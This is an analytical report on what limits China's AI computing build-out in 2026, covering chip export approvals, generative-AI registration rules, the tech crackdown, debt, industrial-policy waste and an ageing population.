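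Blocking H200 purchases doesn't give Huawei extra sales in 2026, because the company already can't make enough chips to meet demand. The policy could still bring benefits later if it leads developers to fix Huawei's software or makes investors confident enough to build more memory factories. To make up for 600,000 lost chips in 2028 alone, Huawei would have to produce about 60% more than the 1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projects from Chinese memory that year.

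The July rules are more sensible than a complete ban. Officials wanted companies to use H200s for training and give preference to Chinese chips for inference, where Huawei is much more competitive. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 3 to 17 trillion tokens a day, depending on the model. Demand from DeepSeek's business customers and outside developers is about 3 to 10 trillion a day. But DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, so a limit on H200s affects the work for which Chinese chips are the worst substitute.

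### Did Beijing's approval set the limit?

Company orders, Washington's licences, Nvidia's supply and Beijing's approvals each limit how many H200s reach the mainland. In the summer of 2026, Beijing's approvals were the tightest limit. Washington had licensed several hundred thousand chips and Nvidia had about 500,000 ready, but Beijing was considering approving fewer than 200,000.

The timing also supports the view that political approval is the binding constraint on deliveries. Almost no H200s arrived in the seven months after Trump's announcement, and the first large deliveries came about six weeks after Beijing relaxed its position.

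Prices are weaker evidence, because AI chips were scarce everywhere in 2026. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne, so demand clearly exceeded supply. The difference in price between a server in Shenzhen and the same server in a Hong Kong warehouse would be a better measure of the value of Beijing's permission.

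Releasing the whole stockpile of H200s would be an even stronger test of whether Beijing's approval is the limit. Installing chips takes three or four months, so if approval is the limit, computing in use should rise by about a third within half a year of the release. If the chips sat in mainland warehouses instead, the limit would be something else, such as a lack of suitable data halls or customers.

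ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards at a total list price of over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is a weaker product that complies with the export controls. Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10% of the orders, or roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards, according to Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026). The Chinese companies had the money for these cards, but Nvidia was short of supply. The orders also count against the idea that weak demand explains the slow arrival of H200s.

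Since mid-November it has been harder to say who is responsible. On 17 November Kress, who had just replaced Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China but gave no reason. The announcement came a day after Washington issued new export rules, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Beijing's restrictions may have contributed by leaving Nvidia with unsold stock, but the halt isn't good evidence of that.

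Washington has also withheld more chips than Beijing has. It approved about 26% of the chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell, and had refused or not yet decided on the other 2.5 million or so. Some of those requests may overlap if several distributors applied to supply the same customer. American policy was not consistent either. The head of the export-control bureau pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

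US export licensing costs Nvidia sales, but it doesn't reduce the computing available to OpenAI or Google, which can buy chips that Nvidia doesn't sell to China. Defenders of Beijing's record sometimes cite it to show that American companies face political limits too, but local opposition to data centres is a better example of politics slowing American AI scaling. China is unusual in restricting its own companies' access to the input they most lack.

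### Registering generative AI services

China's rules for chatbots limit when a company can launch a product but have little direct effect on how much computing it can use. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, companies that offer AI-generated content to the Chinese public must meet two requirements if their service could influence public opinion. They must assess its security and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). These requirements cover most general-purpose chatbots.

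A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what companies have to test:

- **Training data.** Staff check at least 4,000 samples by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- **Answers.** The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from political subversion to discrimination. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.
- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95% of questions on a list that it should not answer, and no more than 5% on a list that it should.

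The provincial branch of the CAC examines the application first, followed by the national office. The process usually takes several months. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot chatbot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone five and a half months later, on 31 August, although the rules were not yet in force for most of that time.

By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services, 238 of them in that year, and by March 2025 the total was 346. These numbers support the view that the government wants chatbots on the market. They don't show that reviews have become faster, because many more companies were applying. The CAC also publishes only the services that pass, so outsiders can't calculate how many fail or give up.

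The measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A developer can therefore build a data centre and train a model before applying for permission to launch it. Review could still slow scaling indirectly, because a late launch leaves a company with less revenue to spend on chips, and filtering training data takes time. Neither effect looks large for the leading developers. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in October, so it can hardly be waiting half a year for permission to launch each version. Chinese developers complain far more about access to computing power, which DeepSeek has repeatedly called its biggest constraint, according to McGuire.

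### The campaign against technology companies

The government's treatment of its internet companies from 2020 to 2022 is the best-known example of political risk in Chinese technology. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised more than $34 billion. Regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in April 2021. The government then banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, and in July 2022 regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan.

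The fines themselves had little effect on China's computing capacity. Alibaba's fine would have paid for about 70 MW of AI data centres at the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI assumes. The greater harm was probably that investors became less willing to fund technology companies and founders less willing to grow them.

That cost is difficult to measure. Investment in Chinese internet companies fell during the campaign, but in 2022 interest rates were also rising, venture capital was shrinking in many countries and major Chinese cities were in lockdown. Comparing the targeted industries with other Chinese industries would remove most of these influences. But if founders everywhere feared they would be next, the comparison industries would suffer too and the effect would look too small. If officials steered money from internet companies towards chipmakers, using chipmakers as the comparison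 would make the effect look too large.

The government has since become friendlier. In February 2025 Xi met entrepreneurs including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and a week later Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. DeepSeek's success a few weeks earlier had given Chinese technology companies a reason to spend more on AI, so the timing doesn't show that the meeting led to Alibaba's promise.

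Leading AI companies don't seem to have trouble raising money now. Cunningham reports that Moonshot's latest funding round valued the company at $35 billion and grew to $3.5 billion because investors wanted more shares than it had planned to sell. The campaign therefore seems to explain little of China's shortage of computing power in 2026, though it may have delayed investment in earlier years, when American chips were easier to buy.

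### Founders, foreign investors and company sales

Officials also try to keep AI expertise in China. In early 2025 news organisations reported that the authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment.

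Changes in foreign investment are harder to attribute to Beijing's decisions, because since January 2025 the United States has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that develop certain AI systems. A drop in American funding could result from Chinese rules, American rules, or investors' expectations of lower profits.

Controls on people and company sales don't remove chips from Chinese data centres, and they may help Chinese AI for a while by keeping experienced researchers at home. The harm would appear later and mostly outside China. A founder who expects Beijing to block a sale to a foreign buyer has a good reason to start the next company in Singapore or California. That company would not appear in Chinese investment statistics.

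## Economic slowdown, the cost of industrial policy and an ageing population

Even if Washington and Beijing let Chinese companies buy every chip they wanted, the companies would still need money to pay for the chips and people to build and run the data centres. Some analysts expect China to run short of money or people because of slowing growth, rising debt, wasteful subsidies and an ageing population. In *2025 letter*, Wang regards this as largely wishful thinking among Western elites. He doesn't rule out trouble from debt or demography, but thinks neither is likely to "break China's humming tech engine".

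### Slower growth and heavier debt

China's economy grew by 4.6% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). The government's target for the year is 4.5 to 5.0%, its lowest in decades, as AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts* notes. In February the IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) projected that growth would fall to 3.4% by 2030 because the labour force would shrink, returns on investment would fall and productivity would grow more slowly.

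Property is the weakest part of the economy. The IMF estimates that housing investment fell from 12.3% of GDP in 2020 to 6.1% in 2025. Investment in property development then fell 20.6% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's investment in real estate development down 20.6 pct in first three quarters* (2026).

The slump also hurts local governments, which relied on selling land rights to developers. In the IMF's accounts, net financing from land sales fell from 2.4% of GDP in 2020 to 0.7% in 2025. Local governments also borrow through about 18,000 financing vehicles, companies set up to raise money outside official budgets. Beijing recognised 14.3 trillion yuan of such hidden debt at the end of 2023, but the IMF thinks the vehicles owe about four times as much. Including the vehicles' debt, the IMF puts government debt at 127% of GDP in 2025 and expects 154% in 2030.

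China's total debt, including that of companies and households, is more than 300% of GDP. Li Xunlei, chief economist at the Chinese brokerage Zhongtai Financial International, notes that debt ratios in the United States, Japan and Germany fell after the pandemic while China's kept rising. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that each extra yuan of borrowing has produced less growth as debt has risen.

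Economists disagree about how much room this leaves. Rogoff (2025), a Harvard economist, considers further stimulus "off the table". Liang (2025) replies that most of the money is owed within China and that the central government could borrow more to rescue local governments. Beijing's ten-year borrowing rate in 2025, about 1.8%, was more consistent with Liang's view. The IMF also rates the risk of a government debt crisis as only moderate, because Chinese savers provide ample cheap funding.

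Falling prices had been increasing the real burden of the debt, but that pressure seems to have eased. Output in the first nine months of 2026 was 5.7 trillion yuan (about 5.6%) higher than a year earlier before adjusting for inflation, and 4.6% higher after, so prices must have risen by about 1%. The IMF had expected them to fall by 0.7% over the year. Higher energy prices may explain part of the change, which would be less welcome than stronger demand.

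### What AI costs beside China's other bills

AI is still a small expense for an economy the size of China's. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* cites a report that ByteDance plans to invest up to $70 billion in 2026. If it spends that much and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu keep up their second-quarter pace, the four companies will invest about 1 trillion yuan this year, compared with a GDP that should be around 148 trillion yuan.

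| Yearly amount | Trillion yuan | Share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported national data-centre plan, one-fifth of the five-year total | 0.4 | 0.3% |
| Investment by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, 2026 | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Planned grid investment, average for 2026–30 | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Government subsidy to social security funds, 2025 | 2.9 | 2.1% |
| State support for favoured industries, 2023 | 5.2 | 4% |
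| Housing investment, 2025 | 8.6 | 6.1% |
| Government borrowing, including off-budget vehicles, 2025 | 20 | 14.3% |

The four companies' total includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out Huawei, the state telecom carriers and smaller developers. Even if the true figure for AI were twice as large, it would be about a quarter of what China invested in housing during the slump. If the government borrowed the entire 1 trillion yuan every year for five years, its debt would rise by about 3.5% of GDP. The IMF already expects a rise of 27 percentage points over that period.

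Matching the United States would be much harder. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts AI investment in the United States at $581 billion this year, or 1.8% of American GDP. The same sum would be about 2.6% of China's GDP. China would need to invest another 2.9 trillion yuan a year, as much as the government put into social security in 2025.

Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to reach 2.8% of American GDP in 2028, or roughly $1 trillion. Matching that would take about 4% of China's GDP, as large a share as the state's support for all its favoured industries together. Chinese companies also get less computing for their money. So China can easily afford its present AI spending, but keeping up with America's would require painful choices.

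Beijing's own plans are far below that scale. In June Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported a blueprint to spend 2 trillion yuan over five years on data centres, most of which state companies such as China Mobile would operate. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) adds that the plan would rely on government debt and use at least 80% Chinese technology. At the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI assumes, the money would equip less than 8 GW.

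*China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (Trivium China, 2026) calls the $295 billion "peanuts" and traces it to officials' January 2025 projection that new data infrastructure would bring in about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. If Trivium is right, the figure is partly a forecast of what companies would spend anyway, so adding it to their budgets would count some of the money twice. It averages about $59 billion a year, less than ByteDance alone plans to invest in 2026.

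### Does a slowdown starve AI or free resources for it?

So far Chinese AI investment has grown while other investment has shrunk. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, found that total investment in China fell in January to July from a year earlier, but investment in information services, microchips and other frontier technologies rose sharply. ByteDance's 2026 budget alone could match the total that Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) gave in November 2025 for the providers as a group.

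There is plenty of money to lend. China saves about 42% of its GDP, and the four companies' investment is less than 2% of that. Banks made 17% fewer new loans in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, even though benchmark lending rates were at historic lows. That looks more like a shortage of willing borrowers than of funds, so a technology company with good prospects should find it easy to borrow. Garcia Herrero, an economist who studies China, argues that Beijing deliberately holds down returns on savings to pay for advanced manufacturing and technology. On this account, the same policy produces both weak consumer spending and strong technology investment.

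The slowdown could free electricity too. China uses about 10,400 TWh a year, so if other demand grew by one percentage point less, that would free about 100 TWh, nearly as much as data centres add each year in Wood Mackenzie's higher forecast. But the slowdown has mostly hit property and shops, not factories. Retail sales of goods rose by 1.1% in the first nine months of 2026, while industrial output rose by 5.3%, high-tech manufacturing by 14.3% and battery production by 39.5%. These factories are probably using some of the electricity that steel mills once used to make steel for new apartment blocks.

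A shortage of money is most likely to hurt local governments. A city that earns less from land has less to spend on cheap rent, tax breaks and electricity subsidies for data centres. It may also struggle to keep providing the kind of support that Guizhou has given to loss-making ones. Construction would slow, but much of the lost building would be the speculative kind that Beijing has been trying to prevent. ByteDance would still rent data-centre halls in places with customers and power.

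In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, by contrast, the Stanford scholars Guo and Xu (2026) argue that an industrial revolution needs strong demand as well as inventions, and that weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices rule one out in China. High wages give American companies a reason to automate, whereas Chinese users get AI services cheaply or for free.

Low prices handicap AI companies, which then have to pay for chips with profits from shopping, games or advertising. Garcia Herrero warns that brutal competition is shrinking those profits too. But Guo and Xu's evidence on users is out of date. They credited China's leading models with 10 to 150 million monthly users each, and ByteDance's Doubao now has 345 million. Their claim that no industrial revolution has ever started outside advanced democratic capitalism is also too strong, since imperial Germany led the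 world in chemicals before 1914. Even if China can't lead an industrial revolution, it could still build a lot of computing power.

A financial crisis would hurt Chinese AI much more than slow growth would. The IMF names a deeper property slump combined with high debt as the main domestic risk. Banks that suddenly had to recognise large losses might cut lending even to good borrowers, and the government would have more urgent uses for its money. American AI investment is more than twice as large relative to the economy, so a loss of investor confidence would do more damage there than in China.

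### What the shipbuilding campaign produced

Earlier campaigns show what Chinese industrial policy tends to achieve. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) examined the drive to make China the world's largest shipbuilder. At the turn of the century, China built less than 10% of the world's ships. The government made shipbuilding a strategic industry in its 2006–2010 plan, and within a few years China had overtaken Japan and South Korea.

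The government published no reliable record of the subsidies, so the researchers had to infer them. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected data on individual shipyards' output and capital, and on ship prices, from 1998 to 2014.
2. They estimated what it cost yards to enter the industry, expand and build ships, before and after the policy began. They treated unexplained falls in these costs as subsidies.
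3. They simulated the world industry with each kind of subsidy switched on or off.

China's support for shipbuilding totalled an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion). Of this, 431 billion helped new yards to open, mainly through cheap land. Another 156 billion lowered the cost of building ships, and 37 billion supported investment.

China's shipbuilding policy raised investment by 140%, the entry of new firms by 120% and the country's share of the world market by over 40%. About 70% of the expansion came at the expense of Japanese and South Korean yards. Each 100 yuan of subsidy brought shipbuilders only 18 yuan of extra profit over their lifetimes, because the money attracted many inefficient yards that later stood idle.

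Production and investment subsidies raised the industry's revenue by 153% of their cost, since large, efficient yards could make the most use of them. Entry subsidies failed even by that measure. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government blocked new yards and directed support to a "White List" of approved firms. Returns improved, although the list favoured state-owned yards over some more efficient ones.

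Cheap land for a new data centre is an entry subsidy, while cheap electricity for a working one is closer to a production subsidy. If shipbuilding is a guide, land deals in dozens of cities will produce many small, poorly used sites, and help with running costs will favour operators that have customers. Zhongwei's policy of paying builders by results should help to avoid poorly used sites.

The timing of subsidies also matters. Barwick and colleagues found that support during a slump would have raised the industry's long-term profits nearly twice as much as support during a boom, when expansion costs more. China's construction slump should make buildings for AI fairly cheap, so this is a good time to subsidise them, but the worldwide boom in chips and memory makes it a bad time to subsidise chip purchases.

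### The national cost of industrial policy

Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), in *Industrial Policy in China*, used listed companies' accounts and the land registry to estimate that cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured sectors total about 4% of GDP a year. They then used a model of the economy to estimate that these and other policies, such as trade barriers, lower productivity by about 1.2% by pushing capital and workers into the wrong firms.

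The IMF's report on China puts the resulting loss of output at about 2% of GDP, or roughly 3 trillion yuan a year, three times what the four big technology companies invest. Chinese officials say the 4% estimate is too high, and it may be, because listed companies may receive more support than others. But it could also be too low, because it leaves out the government's investment funds, which have been important for chipmakers. The European Commission puts state aid in the EU at about 1.5% of GDP, though its total doesn't cover quite the same things as the 4%.

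The waste gets worse when cities copy each other's industrial policies. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a Stanford research centre's summary of work by Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu, reports that companies have lower revenue, profits and productivity in cities that imitate others, although those cities may also have been weaker to begin with. Cities do better when they support industries where they already have an advantage. These findings fit Xi's complaint about every province building AI projects.

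Beijing has not pulled back from industrial policy despite this level of waste. Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* finds that state intervention is spreading to every layer of production. Officials told the IMF that they would cut local subsidies that conflict with national priorities but keep supporting new priority sectors. AI would therefore be among the last industries to lose support if budgets tightened.

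### Solar panels, electric cars and chips

Solar panels and electric cars are the usual examples of success. Wang notes that Americans invented the solar cell, but the industry moved to Germany and then to China. Chinese carmakers take about 18 months to bring a new design to market, while American, German and Japanese ones take five years. Wang largely credits suppliers, skilled workers and fierce competition, and thinks Americans overrate the role of subsidies.

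The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that one successful industry doesn't justify many unsuccessful ones. It argues that failures have greatly outnumbered successes in aircraft and semiconductors, and doubts that even electric cars have been worth the cost. Barwick and colleagues observed that China's steel, car and solar panel industries had many small firms, as its shipbuilding industry did.

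Both sides can be right because they are measuring different things. If a subsidy programme doubled China's computing power but tripled its cost, an economist would call that wasteful, while a government that cared only about computing power would call it a success. The shipbuilding study gives good reason to expect subsidies to raise output inefficiently in this way. Output is what matters in a race for scale, at least while the money lasts, so low returns are weaker evidence against China here than they would be in a debate about living standards.

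The shipbuilding analogy doesn't hold when suppliers can't expand. Shipyards could buy as much steel as they needed, so subsidies produced more ships. While AI chips are scarce, a subsidy for buying them mostly raises their price, and money for memory factories raises output only slowly. Wang writes that the technological successes of 2025 came from investments made a decade earlier. If chips follow that schedule, the large investments of recent years will pay off in the 2030s.

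The gap between old and new computers also makes waste more costly in AI than in shipbuilding. A ship can carry cargo for decades, so even surplus ships are useful. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the extra ships lowered freight rates by 6% and raised China's trade by 5%. AI chips that sit idle until they are outdated bring no comparable benefit.

### How many workers AI needs, and when China will lose them

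China's population fell by 3.4 million in 2025, more than twice the previous year's decline. Births fell to 7.92 million, the fewest since 1939 and less than half the 2015 number. These figures come from Rhodium Group's *China's Demographic Future Is Now*, which projects a further loss of nearly 60 million people between 2026 and 2035. The projection assumes that births stay at their 2025 level and death rates at each age stay at their 2024 level, so the loss would be smaller if health care improved and larger if births kept falling.

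A fall in births takes years to reduce the number of workers. A child born in 2025 won't turn 20 until 2045, and almost everyone who could join the workforce before 2040 is already alive. The smaller generations born in the 2020s will therefore have little effect on hiring before about 2030, when most AI forecasts end.

Retirement will affect the workforce sooner. China had more than 20 million births a year for over a decade from 1962, and those people are now reaching their sixties. Only about 16 million people were born in 2015, and they will turn 20 in 2035. The workforce could therefore shrink by at least 4 million people a year in the early 2030s, and perhaps by twice that when the largest generations retire. That is 0.5 to 1% a year of a working-age population of roughly 900 million. Beijing is raising the retirement age, which will slow the decline.

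| Year | Working people per elderly person (Rhodium Group) | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 4.4 | Population falls by 1.4 million |
| 2030 | 3.5 | Most AI forecasts end around here |
| 2035 | 2.8 | Deaths reach about 15 million a year |
| 2045 | No estimate | Children born in 2025 turn 20 |

AI scaling needs few people relative to China's workforce. If the whole Chinese AI industry employed a million engineers and researchers, they would be about 0.1% of the working-age population. Wang makes the same point about chips and electric cars, which do not need "a workforce of many millions". South Korea still makes electronics very successfully despite having one of the world's fastest-shrinking populations, though it built that industry when its population was much younger.

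China is unlikely to run short of construction workers either. If Chinese companies built 5 GW of data centres a year, the buildings, land and utility works would cost about 400 billion yuan a year, using Epoch AI's assumptions. Yearly housing investment has fallen by more than ten times that amount since 2020, about 4.3 trillion yuan. The IMF finds spare labour concentrated in construction and services, and Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese data-centre builders face no labour shortage. Particular trades could still be scarce, because bricklayers, for example, would need training to wire a substation.

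China's youth unemployment rate was 16.5% in December 2025, so for now the country has too few jobs for its young people, even if it lacks experienced chip engineers. Better training or returning emigrants could ease the shortage of engineers within a few years, but a higher birth rate would not help before the 2040s.

### Where Chinese researchers choose to work

Emigration affects AI research sooner than the birth rate does. Wang notes that many researchers at leading American laboratories earned degrees at Chinese universities. Many prefer to stay in the United States because they may earn ten times as much there, have more computing power and can work with the best colleagues. Guo and Xu add that breakthroughs made at Chinese institutions have rarely, if ever, won major international AI awards. Awards often come years after the work, so they are a poor guide to where the best research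 is happening in 2026.

Wang nonetheless doubts that the American advantage in talent will last. Uncertainty about immigration policy, family ties or a preference for life in Shanghai could bring people home. Losing one exceptional scientist can matter more than a million fewer births. The precedent is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped China build missiles after the United States deported him early in the Cold War.

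If China stays short of chips, it will find it harder to attract the researchers who could make better use of them, because researchers want computing power for their experiments. The AI Futures Project's model of AI research also suggests that returning researchers would help less than their numbers imply until they had more computing power.

### The case that ageing already matters

Rhodium Group argues that ageing is already affecting the economy through pensions and consumer spending. The government put a record 2.9 trillion yuan into the social security funds in 2025, or 10.1% of its general budget. Without this money, the funds would have run a deficit of 1.4 trillion yuan and used up their reserves in about 11 years. The subsidy rose by about 300 billion yuan in one year, equal to three-quarters of the yearly amount in the reported national data-centre plan.

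Ageing also weakens the market for AI products if families spend less. Rhodium Group links ageing to weak consumption, slow credit growth and low interest rates. But lower interest rates make data centres cheaper to finance, and a shortage of workers gives companies a reason to automate. If Guo and Xu are right that expensive labour creates demand for AI, ageing should eventually strengthen that demand in China.

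The pension problem is therefore a stronger argument than the shortage of workers, but it threatens state spending in general more than AI. Private companies pay for most of the chips, and Beijing could protect 400 billion yuan a year for data centres while cutting other programmes. The pressure would become serious if China tried to match American investment with public money. The IMF estimates that the higher retirement age will save 1.8% of GDP a year in pension spending, which would cover much of the cost of such an effort, but not until 2040.
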